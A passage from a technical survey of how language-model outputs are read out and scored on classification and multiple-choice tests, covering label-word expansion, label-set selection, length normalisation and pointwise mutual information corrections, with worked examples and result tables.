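The figures are averages over three runs on 100 fables, with standard deviations. Marcuzzo and colleagues conclude that either method is valid. If the models had divided their probability evenly among the options, sampling would often have picked a different letter, so the close agreement suggests that one letter usually had most of the probability. With 100 items, the test could easily miss a difference of a few points.

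Measured accuracy also depends on whether the model answers in the expected format. The benchmark's standard prompt includes one solved example. Without it, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the full benchmark fell from 70.6% to 50.4%, mainly because many replies were in an invalid format. Reading the letters' probabilities instead would have given those items a label.

### Whether more label words help

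The best evidence for longer word lists comes from older models that predict the next word without seeing a list of labels in the prompt. In *Yuan 1.0*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) reported large gains on a Chinese model with 245 billion parameters. They suspected that some labels had an advantage from being more common in the training text. Finding label words of equal frequency by hand was too difficult, so they expanded each label into five synonyms using a collection of more than eight million Chinese words and phrases. They also divided the probability of each prediction by its probability when "N/A" replaced the input.

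| Task | Classes | Original readout | Synonyms and division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2 | 54.3% | 86.9% |
| News titles | 15 | 53.3% | 57.2% |
| Scientific subjects | 67 | 38.0% | 48.0% |

On product reviews, the original readout was only slightly better than guessing, although the model's output contained enough information for 87% accuracy. Wu and colleagues give results only for the two changes together, so the table does not show how much the synonyms contributed. The division alone might account for most of the gain.

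In *kNN-Prompt*, Shi, Michael and colleagues (2022) tested the two kinds of change separately on GPT-2 Large. Their basic readout used one word per class, such as "great" and "terrible" after "It was". They then expanded each word into a group and summed the group's probabilities. They built each group from the five words with the most similar GloVe vectors, which represent words by the other words that appear near them in text, and any synonyms from ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts. They also tried dividing each word's probability by its probability after a short generic cue.

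The third component, retrieval, stores 465 million tokens of unlabelled text and looks up the 1,024 stored contexts most similar to the prompt. The words that followed those contexts form a second distribution over next tokens. The final prediction gives this distribution a weight of 30% and GPT-2's own distribution 70%. The table gives average accuracy over nine tasks, including sentiment, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another.

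| Readout | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Large with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| One word per class | 56.2% | 56.6% |
| Word groups | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Division by the generic cue | 65.0% | 64.2% |
| Word groups and division | 67.1% | 69.6% |

Without retrieval, word groups alone raised the average by 7.2 points and division alone by 8.8. If the two gains were independent, using both would add about 16 points, but it added 10.9, so the two methods seem to correct some of the same errors. The gains in Yuan 1.0 probably don't separate cleanly into a part from the synonyms and a part from the division either, though the models and tasks are different.

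At most 1,024 different tokens can follow the retrieved contexts, so all other tokens have a probability of exactly zero in the second distribution. A label had a probability above zero 45.8% of the time with one word per class and 78% of the time with word groups. Retrieval raised accuracy by 0.4 points with one word per class and by 3.1 points with word groups, presumably because the additional words let the readout use more of what the system had retrieved.

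The groups were far from perfect. The one for "terrible" included "plain" and "upset", and the one for "great" included "gorgeous". Such mistakes have fairly little effect on the sum, because a word the model rarely produces after "It was" adds almost nothing to it. A misplaced word that is common in that position would distort it more.

### Taking the word list from the model

Both methods above rely on an outside source of related words. Zhao, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Language Models Can be Fully Zero-Shot Learners*, instead took the list from the model. Every language model represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Their method, NPPrompt, works as follows:

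1. Find the tokens whose embeddings are closest to that of the class name. The measure is cosine similarity S, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction.
2. Give each token v in the list V_c the weight w(v, c) = exp(S(v, c)) / Σ_u exp(S(u, c)), where u runs over the list. The weights for a class add up to 1.
3. Run the model and compute Q(c) = Σ_v w(v, c) × z_v, where z_v is the token's logit.
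4. Output the class with the highest Q.

For the class "sports", the ten closest tokens in RoBERTa-large include "Sports", "sport", "sporting", "athletics" and "athletes". About half are "sport" or "sports" with different capitalization or spacing. The similarities range from 1.00 to 0.61, which gives the class name about 13% of the total weight and the tenth token about 9%. These nearly equal weights probably explain why two other ways of weighting the words gave similar accuracy.

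Using logits instead of probabilities matters more. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token at that position. Averaging logits therefore ranks the classes by the geometric mean of their words' probabilities, whereas the mean rule uses the ordinary average. In the film example, with equal weights, the geometric mean is 0.043 for the positive list and 0.032 for the negative one, so the label is positive. The ordinary mean gave a negative label. The results differ because the low probability of "terrible" reduces the negative list's geometric mean much more than its ordinary mean.

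One very improbable word can thus greatly lower a class's score, and long lists are more likely to contain such words. This fits the results on the news dataset AG News, where combining logits worked better than combining probabilities for short lists but worse for lists of more than 30 words per class. The best result came from combining logits over lists of 12 words.

RoBERTa is a masked model, but Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on the smallest GPT-2, which predicts the next token. For both models, the table compares the method with a readout that uses label words chosen by people.

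| Dataset | Classes | Words chosen by people | NPPrompt, RoBERTa-large | NPPrompt, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 79.6% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 71.7% | 86.8% | 78.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 92.0% | 94.2% | 83.7% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 2 | 87.3% | 93.9% | 85.6% |

NPPrompt gained 15 points on the dataset with 14 classes and only two on film reviews. People can easily think of words for "positive" and "negative", but a topic such as "natural place" needs many words. For that class, even NPPrompt needed three handwritten keywords, "river", "lake" and "mountain". It built a word list around each keyword, averaged within each list, and then applied the best-word rule by using the highest of the three averages.

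The GPT-2 results show that NPPrompt works on a next-token model, but they do not show how much the longer lists helped, because there was no matching test with words chosen by people. The reported accuracies are also the best over several list lengths, which gives NPPrompt an advantage, though probably a small one, since accuracy changed little with list length.

NPPrompt on RoBERTa-large averaged 90.0% over the four datasets, while GPT-3 averaged 86.0%, despite having about 500 times as many parameters. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of the smaller model's potential. However, GPT-3's prompt included descriptions of the classes, and its predicted token served as its answer. The four-point difference therefore comes from differences in model, prompt and readout, and GPT-3 might have done better with a word list of its own.

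*Enhancing Small Language Models for Cross-Lingual Generalized Zero-Shot Classification* (2025) applies the same scoring formula to the logits of either the next token or a masked token.

Automatic lists can also contain words that fit several classes equally well. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), on detecting implicit hate speech, filters them out with embeddings. It computes each candidate word's similarity to every class name and keeps the words whose similarities have the highest standard deviation. A word equally close to all the classes has a standard deviation of zero, so the filter removes it.

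Such a filter tests a word's meaning but not its fit with the template, so a word close to the class name can pass and still be a poor label word because of grammar. NPPrompt's template for AG News was "A ___ news", and its list for "business" included "businessmen", which hardly fits there.

### Label words that appear in the prompt

Prompts for instruction-tuned models usually name the possible labels and ask the model to choose one. Changing the label words then changes the prompt as well as the readout. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, measured the effect on stance classification, which means deciding whether a text supports or opposes a claim. The task has no standard labels, so some datasets use "for" and "against", and others use "pro" and "con" or "agree" and "disagree".

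The study kept the template fixed and tried between 31 and 248 sets of synonyms on each of nine datasets. The models generated their answers by greedy decoding, and more than 95% of the answers exactly matched one of the listed labels. The results are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of all classes and have a maximum of 1. The F1 score for a class combines the share of predictions of that class that are correct with the share of its items that the model labels correctly. The table gives four of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

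| Model and dataset | Worst labels | Dataset's own labels | Best labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IBMCS (2 classes) | 0.300 | 0.759 | 0.898 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SemEval (3 classes) | 0.166 | 0.467 | 0.706 |
| Llama 3 8B, Emergent (3 classes) | 0.387 | 0.467 | 0.740 |
| Flan-T5-XL, Perspectrum (2 classes) | 0.836 | 0.939 | 0.940 |

Even the smallest gap between best and worst among the 27 combinations, in the last row, is 0.10. Some of the lowest scores came from models that gave nearly every item the same label. Flan-T5 almost always answered "support" on SemEval when the options were "support", "deny" and "neither". Llama 3 chose "con" far too often on Emergent when the options were "pro", "con" and "neutral".

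As with templates, the gap between the best and worst synonym sets grows with the number of sets compared. Most researchers use the dataset's own labels. Averaged over the nine datasets, these labels scored within about 0.02 of the average synonym set for each of the three models, but on some datasets they scored much worse than the best set.

The order of the labels in the prompt mattered less on average. Reordering them changed the score by 0.01 to 0.04 for Flan-T5, 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama 3 and 0.04 to 0.16 for Llama 3.1, depending on the dataset. Li and colleagues found that reordering the best label sets could lower the score by more than 0.2 but raised it by less than 0.1, while reordering poor sets sometimes raised it a lot. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because they picked the best and worst sets by their scores in one order, and sets that scored high or low partly by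 luck would tend to score closer to the average in another.

Longer labels, such as "agree with the claim" instead of "agree", usually made little difference. Explaining the labels in the prompt did not solve the problem either. On Emergent, an explanation raised Llama 3's worst score from 0.39 to 0.56, still well below its best of 0.74, and lowered Flan-T5's worst from 0.49 to 0.38.

To choose labels without labelled data, Li and colleagues looked at activity inside the network. They found that good label sets tended to produce fewer extreme values among the neurons of the last layer. Kurtosis measures how extreme the outliers in a set of values are:

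Kurtosis(N) = E[(N − μ)⁴] / (E[(N − μ)²])²,

where N is the output of a neuron, μ is the mean over the neurons and E stands for the average. The fourth power makes a few large deviations count heavily. The method, called LOADS, runs each candidate label set on 100 unlabelled items and picks the set with the lowest average kurtosis.

In tests on five models and eleven datasets, including two on news and tweet topics, the labels LOADS picked beat the datasets' original labels in 41 of 55 model-dataset pairs. They did better in 21 of 22 pairs with the two Llama models, but in only 20 of 33 with Gemma 2 and two Flan-T5 models. The two largest losses, about 0.14 each, were with the larger Flan-T5 on AG News and on SCD, a stance dataset drawn from debates. Flan-T5's training data included AG News, so the model may already have learned that dataset's original labels. The link between kurtosis and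 accuracy is only a correlation, which was close to zero on some datasets.

Li and colleagues also tested a word list like those in the earlier studies. They kept the original labels in the prompt and added the probabilities of synonyms to each class's total. The score changed by less than 0.01 in 51 of the 55 cases, and the largest change was a loss of 0.024. They attribute this to the high probability that the models already gave to the chosen label. Summing over synonyms had added seven points on GPT-2, where the prompts for most tasks did not list the options. When the prompt does list them, an instruction-tuned model gives little probability to other words, so adding synonyms changes little, and the words in the prompt affect the score far more than the rule for combining probabilities.

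## Correcting for the length of an answer

Most of the label words discussed so far are single tokens, but in many tests the candidate answers are phrases or sentences of different lengths, such as "iron" and "a mixture of iron and nickel". An additional token can lower an answer's total log-probability but never raise it, so a readout that picks the answer with the highest total tends to pick short ones. Researchers call this length bias.

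When the tokens in two answers are about equally predictable, the answer with fewer tokens has the higher total log-probability. A longer answer can still score higher if its tokens are predictable enough. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.6 each have a total log-probability of −5.1, while a single token with a probability of 0.001 has a log-probability of −6.9.

The total correctly ranks the candidates by how often they would appear if a program sampled many continuations of the prompt. But a test is meant to measure whether the model can identify the right answer, and the number of words in an option often reflects only how the test writer happened to phrase it.

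### Dividing by tokens, characters or bytes

The usual remedy is to divide the total by the length of the answer. For a prompt x and an answer y, the common scores are:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Raw | log P(y \| x) |
| Per token | log P(y \| x) / number of tokens in y |
| Per character | log P(y \| x) / number of characters in y |
| Per byte | log P(y \| x) / number of bytes in y |

In the following invented example, the choice of unit decides the answer.

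| Answer | Tokens | Characters | Raw | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 16 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −0.188 |
| B | 5 | 20 | −4.5 | −0.9 | −0.225 |

A ranks first by raw score and by per-character score, but B ranks first by per-token score. B is 2.5 times as long as A in tokens but only 1.25 times as long in characters, so dividing by characters helps B much less than dividing by tokens.

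The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and different models use different tokenizers. Suppose a second model gives A and B the same total probabilities as the first but splits A into four tokens instead of two. A's per-token score is then −0.75, which is higher than B's −0.9, so the per-token readout picks A instead of B. The per-character and per-byte scores would not change, because the number of characters or bytes depends only on the text.

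In *Multiple Choice Normalization in LM Evaluation* (2021), the research group EleutherAI says it left the per-token score out of its testing library, which Biderman and colleagues describe, because the score depends on the tokenizer. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, consider this irrelevant because the score only has to rank one model's answers to one question, and the tokenizer stays the same throughout. That is true of a single prediction, but researchers usually want to compare accuracies between models, and then a difference in tokenizers can look like a difference in knowledge.

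Plain English text has the same number of characters and bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an accented letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. The choice between counting characters and counting bytes can matter when the options for one question mix scripts, for example when one option is a number in digits and another is a number written out in Chinese.

EleutherAI's library reports raw accuracy as "acc" and per-byte accuracy as "acc_norm", and both names appear in many papers. Practice still varied in 2026. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) reports raw and per-token accuracy side by side for a set of school science questions, to avoid treating either as definitive when the answers differ in length. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics with three options per question, reports length-normalised scores for open models so that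 short answers such as "(0,0)" have no advantage.

### Four scores on ten tasks

Gu and colleagues compared raw, per-token and per-character scores on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They also divided the probability of each answer by its probability after the cue "Answer:" alone, as Brown and colleagues did for some of GPT-3's tasks. The prompts contained five solved examples, so these are not zero-shot results. The prompts did not list the options, and each model scored the full text of every answer. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 models.

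| Task | Raw | Per token | Per character | Divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 43.7% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 49.0% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 77.0% | 76.5% | 78.7% | 70.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 66.6% | 65.3% | 67.6% | 68.4% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 57.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 61.2% |
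| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 39.5% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.0% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 54.1% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 64.1% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 51.5% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 53.0% |

In the tenth task, WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two words fits a blank. The readout puts each word into the sentence and compares the probabilities of the text after the blank. That text is the same for both options, so no correction for length can change the result.

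No rule was best on every benchmark. On HellaSwag, the per-character score was best for all 15 models and raised average accuracy by 17 points over the raw score. On OpenBookQA, dividing by the prior was best for all 15 and raised accuracy by 21 points. However, dividing by the prior lowered accuracy by an average of 13 points on PIQA. It also raised accuracy on the harder school science questions but lowered it by seven points on the easier ones.

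The best rule also depended on the model. On MMLU, dividing by the prior worked best for eight models, most of them among the weaker ones, while the per-character score worked best for all five of the strongest. Using a single rule for MMLU will therefore slightly favour one group or the other, though the differences were mostly below two points.

Gu and colleagues chose one rule for each task, mainly by looking at which gave the highest accuracy. Averaged over the models, their choice was never more than 1.1 points below each model's best rule. They made an exception for BoolQ, where the per-character score was the best for seven of the 15 models. The two possible answers in BoolQ, "yes" and "no", are single tokens, so there is no difference in token length to correct. Dividing by the number of characters favours "yes" only because it has one more letter.

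Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.50 and "yes" 0.42, with log-probabilities of −0.693 and −0.868. OLMES counts the space before a word, so the lengths are three and four characters. Dividing by length gives −0.231 for "no" and −0.217 for "yes", so "yes" is chosen even though it is less probable. For Pythia-1B, the smallest model in the comparison, the per-character score raised accuracy on BoolQ from 56.6% to 61.1%. This gain arises only because "yes" happens to be longer than "no". A rule can therefore raise accuracy without measuring anything better, which weakens the case for choosing rules by accuracy on the other tasks.

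### Why dividing by length can go too far

In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, Oostermeijer (2026) found that length normalisation often over-corrects, replacing a bias toward short answers with a bias toward long ones.

A simple calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. The first word or two of an answer are often hard to predict because they settle which answer it is, while many later words follow easily. Suppose an answer has two tokens and a total log-probability of −3.0, or −1.5 per token. Adding three nearly certain tokens with a log-probability of −0.1 each lowers the total only to −3.3 but improves the average to −0.66, even though the added tokens may say nothing new.

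More generally, suppose that equally good answers with L tokens typically have a log-probability of

log P = −(a + bL),

where a is a fixed cost of choosing the answer and b is the cost of each token. The raw score then falls by b with each token. Dividing by L gives −(a/L + b), which rises as L grows. The division removes the cost per token but spreads the fixed cost over more tokens in a long answer than in a short one.

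With a = 2 and b = 0.5, an answer of two tokens has a total of −3.0 and an answer of five tokens has −4.5, the same totals as A and B in the earlier example. If these values of a and b were typical of the test, A and B would be equally good for their lengths. A would have the higher raw score only because it is short, and B would have the higher per-token score only because it is long.

The over-correction is largest for short answers. The typical average rises by 0.6 between two and five tokens but by only 0.013 between 20 and 23 tokens, while the raw score falls by 1.5 in both cases. This may partly explain why dividing by length worked so well on HellaSwag, where the options are long continuations of a text, and did little on CommonsenseQA, where they are short.

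Other results suggest that dividing by length is unreliable for short answers. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, reports both raw and per-byte accuracy for several prompts. The two accuracies hardly differed when the options had similar lengths. When the lengths varied slightly, per-byte accuracy was unexpectedly lower than raw accuracy for most models. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models treated class labels of different lengths inconsistently even after standard length normalisation. Its method also corrects for the model's preference for certain labels, treating each label as a whole instead of token by token, and raised F1 by up to 10%.

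Some researchers have tried dividing by less than the full length. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) used language models to predict which of two sentences people would find more probable. One of its scores divides the log-probability of a sentence with T tokens by ((5 + T)/6)^0.8, which grows more slowly than T. For A and B in the example, this gives −2.65 and −2.99, so A still scores higher, but by much less than with the raw score. The constants 5 and 0.8 are a convention and may not fit a particular test.

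### A prior over answer length

Oostermeijer proposes a rule called Bayesian accuracy. A prior describes what someone assumes before seeing the evidence, and a posterior combines the prior with the evidence. Bayesian accuracy computes the posterior probability of each candidate under an explicit prior over answer length. An item counts as correct if the right answer has the highest posterior probability.

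A simple version of such a rule, again as an illustration and not as the paper's own formula, gives each length L a weight w(L). For candidates a₁, …, a_n with lengths L₁, …, L_n,

P(candidate i | x) = w(L_i) × P(a_i | x) / Σ_j w(L_j) × P(a_j | x).

If all lengths have the same weight, the ranking is that of the raw score. The raw score therefore also makes an assumption about length, even though nobody states it. If the weights grow as w(L) = exp(bL), taking logarithms gives the score

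log P(a_i | x) + b × L_i.

The rule adds a fixed amount b to the score for each token instead of dividing the score by the number of tokens. If the original scores follow the pattern −(a + bL), the corrected score is −a at every length. With b = 0.5, A scores −3.0 + 1.0 = −2.0 and B scores −4.5 + 2.5 = −2.0.

Oostermeijer describes the new rule as removing linear length effects, in which the score rises or falls by the same amount for each additional unit of length. The rule needs no further runs of the model, because the testing software already has the log-probability and length of every answer. Dividing by an answer's prior probability requires a second run. Across benchmarks and with different numbers of solved examples, Bayesian accuracy consistently had less measured length bias than either the raw or the length-normalised score.

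The benefit depends on the prior. In the illustration, b = 0.4 gives scores of −2.2 for A and −2.5 for B, so A scores higher. With b = 0.6, the scores are −1.8 and −1.5, so B scores higher. An experimenter needs a value for b, and estimating it from the test's correct answers would use labelled data.

A single value of b also assumes that each token lowers the log-probability by about the same amount in every answer. A chemical name may consist of several tokens that are hard to predict when the name first appears, while the rest of an idiom of the same length is almost certain after its first word. A linear correction adjusts both by the same amount. If the drop in log-probability per token changes along an answer, some length bias will remain.

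The correct answers in a test may also differ in length from the wrong ones, for example because the test's author added qualifications to make the correct option strictly true. In such a test, a readout that picks long answers more often would not necessarily be biased, and a prior that favoured long answers would raise accuracy. The score would then partly measure how well the prior fits the author's habits.

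Researchers can avoid the problem when they write the options themselves. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the numerical precision they are running at, gives all candidate answers the same format and number of tokens, as in "16-bit". Ranking the answers by raw score or by per-token score then always gives the same top answer. This is harder to do with existing exams, since rewriting the options changes the test.

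### Whether less bias gives a truer ranking

A readout can have low length bias and still be poor. For example, a program that picked answers at random would have no length bias but would measure nothing. Correcting for length improves a comparison of models only if length affects some models more than others and the correction removes that difference.

In Gu and colleagues' results on HellaSwag, the raw score understated what every model could do but ranked the models in nearly the same order as the per-character score. Switching to the per-character score raised each model's accuracy by between 9 and 20 points and changed the order of only six of the 105 pairs of models.

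On CommonsenseQA, switching from the raw score to the per-character score raised average accuracy by only one point, but the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B-0424 fell from 71.6% to 63.5%, and from fifth to eleventh of the 15 models. No other model lost accuracy. When the prompt listed the options and the model had to name a letter, so that answer length played no part, OLMo scored 85.8%, the highest of all. This suggests that the per-character ranking is the misleading one, but OLMo may simply have been unusually good at questions with lettered options.

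In the 2022 study of human judgments, accounting for the number of tokens improved the predictions by an average of 0.95% and left the order of the models unchanged. People's choices served as a standard that did not depend on the readout. Most benchmarks have no such standard, because the only measure of a model's knowledge is another score that also depends on a readout.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared existing corrections by looking for indirect signs of a good readout. The signs were that scores rose steadily with training, that the best model scored clearly above chance, and that the ranking of the models stayed stable from one saved version to the next. They used 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, saved at 11 points during training on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. For each sign, they took pairs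 of test procedures that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option did better.

The per-character score won 55% of its comparisons, mainly because its results were more clearly separated from chance. Dividing by the prior won even more of the comparisons on separation from chance, 66%, but only 18% of those on steady improvement. On three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it won only 17% of the comparisons on separation from chance. A correction that raises accuracy can therefore be a poor way to tell whether a model is still learning.

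These percentages combine accuracy with measures that depend on the size of the scores as well as the order of the answers. One of these measures is meant to be the probability of the correct answer, but it can exceed 1 after division by the prior. That measure may account for some of the poor result, so the result does not show that dividing by the prior makes accuracy itself a worse guide.

The choice of procedure can nevertheless reverse a ranking. In a comparison by Qian, Samuel and colleagues, two procedures ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, with 12 of the 15 pairs swapping places (a rank correlation of −0.6). One procedure used the raw score and the other the per-character score, but they also differed in whether the prompt listed the options, how they measured success and how they averaged the tasks. The reversal therefore cannot be attributed to the correction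 for length.

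## When several wordings share the probability of one answer

A good answer can have a low probability because of its length, but also because it can often be worded in several ways. The model divides the answer's probability among these wordings, and the readout uses only the probability of the one that the test's author chose.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this problem after the surface form, the exact string that expresses an idea. Their main example is a question from CommonsenseQA: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A person picks "whirlpool bath" because nothing else on the list makes sense. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which are also good answers and much more common.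 This can leave so little probability for "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" gets more.

The problem arises only when the readout scores fixed strings. If the model wrote out its answer, "bathtub" would count as correct. In another example from the paper, the question is which North American nation has the most people. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) give a small numerical example in *Reversal Blessing*. The question is "Who barks?", the options are "dog" and "cat", and the model's vocabulary contains only "dog", "puppy" and "cat", with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. "Cat" is chosen because it has the highest raw score, although the two words for a dog have a combined probability of 0.6.

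One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer. The word groups described earlier do this roughly for one-word labels. Nobody can list every wording of a phrase or sentence, so Holtzman and colleagues looked for a correction that does not require such a list.

### Dividing by the probability without the question

Their correction starts from pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a question x and an answer y,

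PMI(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y) ].

The fraction is how many times more probable the answer becomes after the question. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare string, so its probability after the question can be small and still be thousands of times its usual probability.

PMI has a useful symmetry. The probability of the question and answer together is P(x) × P(y | x), and it is also P(y) × P(x | y). Setting these equal and dividing by P(x) × P(y) gives

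P(y | x) / P(y) = P(x | y) / P(x).

For a fixed question x, P(x) is the same for every option y, so ranking the options by PMI is the same as ranking them by P(x | y), the probability of the question given the answer. This scores every option on the same string, and two good answers can both score highly because neither takes probability from the other.

In the miniature example, suppose that without the question the probabilities are 0.2 for "dog", 0.2 for "puppy" and 0.6 for "cat". The ratios are 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for "dog" and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for "cat", so PMI picks "dog".

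Estimating P(y) is difficult in practice. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave wildly varying values for answers without any context. They therefore replaced P(y) with the probability of the answer after a short string typical of the task, such as "because" for questions about causes or "the answer is:" for general questions. The result is domain conditional PMI:

PMI_DC(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x_domain).

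Brown and colleagues' earlier version always used a generic cue. Below, "PMI" means the domain conditional version, and an answer's "prior" is its probability after the short string.

A short calculation shows what the division removes. Let G be the set of all wordings of an answer. The probability of one wording y is the probability of the whole set times the share that y has within it:

P(y | x) = P(G | x) × P(y | G, x).

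The prior factors in the same way. If y has the same share of G with and without the question, the shares cancel, and the ratio becomes P(G | x) / P(G | x_domain). The score then no longer depends on how the wordings share the probability, but it is divided by the prior of the idea itself, which would not happen if we summed the wordings' probabilities.

Adding up the wordings and using PMI can therefore give different answers. Suppose the priors in the miniature example were 0.4 for "dog", 0.4 for "puppy" and 0.2 for "cat". Adding up the wordings would still favour the dog by 0.6 to 0.4, but PMI would favour the cat, with 2 for "cat" and 0.75 for "dog". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a new competition among different questions for the same answer. An answer that fits many questions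 gets a lower PMI with each of them.

### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues compared the scores on four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3, using 16 test sets and no solved examples. For every model, PMI was the best method or tied for best on at least ten of the 16 sets. The table shows some of the results for the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters).

| Test set | Raw | Per token | PMI |
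|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| TREC (type of question) | 47.2% | 25.4% | 58.4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 63.6% | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 75.4% | 75.4% | 74.7% |
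| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The largest gains and losses are much bigger than the typical difference between two neighbouring sizes of GPT-3. On film reviews, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 54.5% with the raw score, barely above chance, and 80.0% with PMI. On news topics, PMI lowered its accuracy from 64.2% to 57.4%.

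Holtzman and colleagues examined the three test sets on which PMI did not do consistently well. The wrong endings in HellaSwag are machine-written and often strange in themselves, so how natural an ending sounds helps identify the correct one, but PMI largely removes that clue. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which favours the raw score. The yes-or-no questions in BoolQ were too hard for most of these models. Always giving the more common answer scored 62.2%, and no method beat that except on the largest GPT-3.

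They also ran the film-review test with 15 prompt templates. PMI was more accurate on average than the raw score for all eight models, but the advantage ranged from 12.5 points for the largest GPT-2 (57.3% to 69.8%) to 2.0 points for the smallest (56.8% to 58.8%). For the largest GPT-3 it was 2.3 points. The standard deviation across templates was larger with PMI for seven of the eight models, so PMI does not reduce the effect of template choice.

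### Scoring the question instead of the answer

PMI removes other effects besides competition between wordings, so these gains do not show that competition was the cause. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, because its causes and effects can swap places. In one of their examples, the prompt is "The bar closed because" and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". Reversing the order gives two prompts, "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", with the same continuation, "the bar closed". The readout picks the prompt that makes this continuation more probable. Since only this one string is scored, different wordings cannot compete for probability.

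In the original order, GPT-3 wrongly gives "it was crowded" a higher raw score than "it was 3 AM". PMI and the reversed version both rank "it was 3 AM" higher. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowers the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20, making it about 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, the same change leaves the log-probability of "the bar closed" at about −12.

Across the whole test, the effect of reversing the order was much less clear:

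| Model | Raw, original | PMI, original | Any of the three scores, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125M | 61.0% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-2, 350M | 67.0% | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-2, 760M | 69.8% | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.6B | 69.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-3, 2.7B | 68.4% | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 75.8% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| GPT-3, 13B | 79.2% | 84.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-3, 175B | 85.2% | 89.2% | 83.6% |

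Raw, per-token and PMI scores agree in the reversed version because the continuation is the same for both options. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason why the raw score does worse than PMI. If so, reversing the order, which removes the competition, should have helped the raw score about as much as PMI did. On average, however, PMI added 2.9 points and reversing the order added only 0.7. For the two largest models, PMI added four or five points, while reversing the order slightly lowered accuracy.

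They attribute PMI's advantage over the reversed version to the more natural phrasing of the original items. The awkward wording of the reversed items may have hidden a gain from removing the competition, in which case the experiment cannot show how large that gain was.

Most datasets are hard to rewrite this way. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models that read text from right to left and can compute the probability of a question given the answer after it. They compared these with ordinary models of the same size that were trained on the same text and used length-normalised scores.

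| Test set | Left to right, 8B | Right to left, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 45.0% | 48.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.2% | 45.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| ARC (both parts) | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| HellaSwag | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 77.8% | 59.1% |

The right-to-left models did better on four of the eleven tasks and worse on seven. They gained and lost accuracy on mostly the same datasets as PMI, as the symmetry would suggest. Some of the losses may instead have occurred because the right-to-left models predicted their training text slightly less well. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell by 22 points, even though scoring the question removes competition between the wordings of an answer.

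### How much competition there can be

Wiegreffe and colleagues approached the problem by asking how much probability other wordings could have taken. If L is the set of options and G_ℓ contains all the wordings of option ℓ, the total competition is

SFC = Σ [ P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x) ], summed over the options in L.

This cannot be computed without knowing every wording. The probability of the listed options can be, and its total is the probability mass on answer choices:

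PMA = Σ P(ℓ | x), summed over the options in L.

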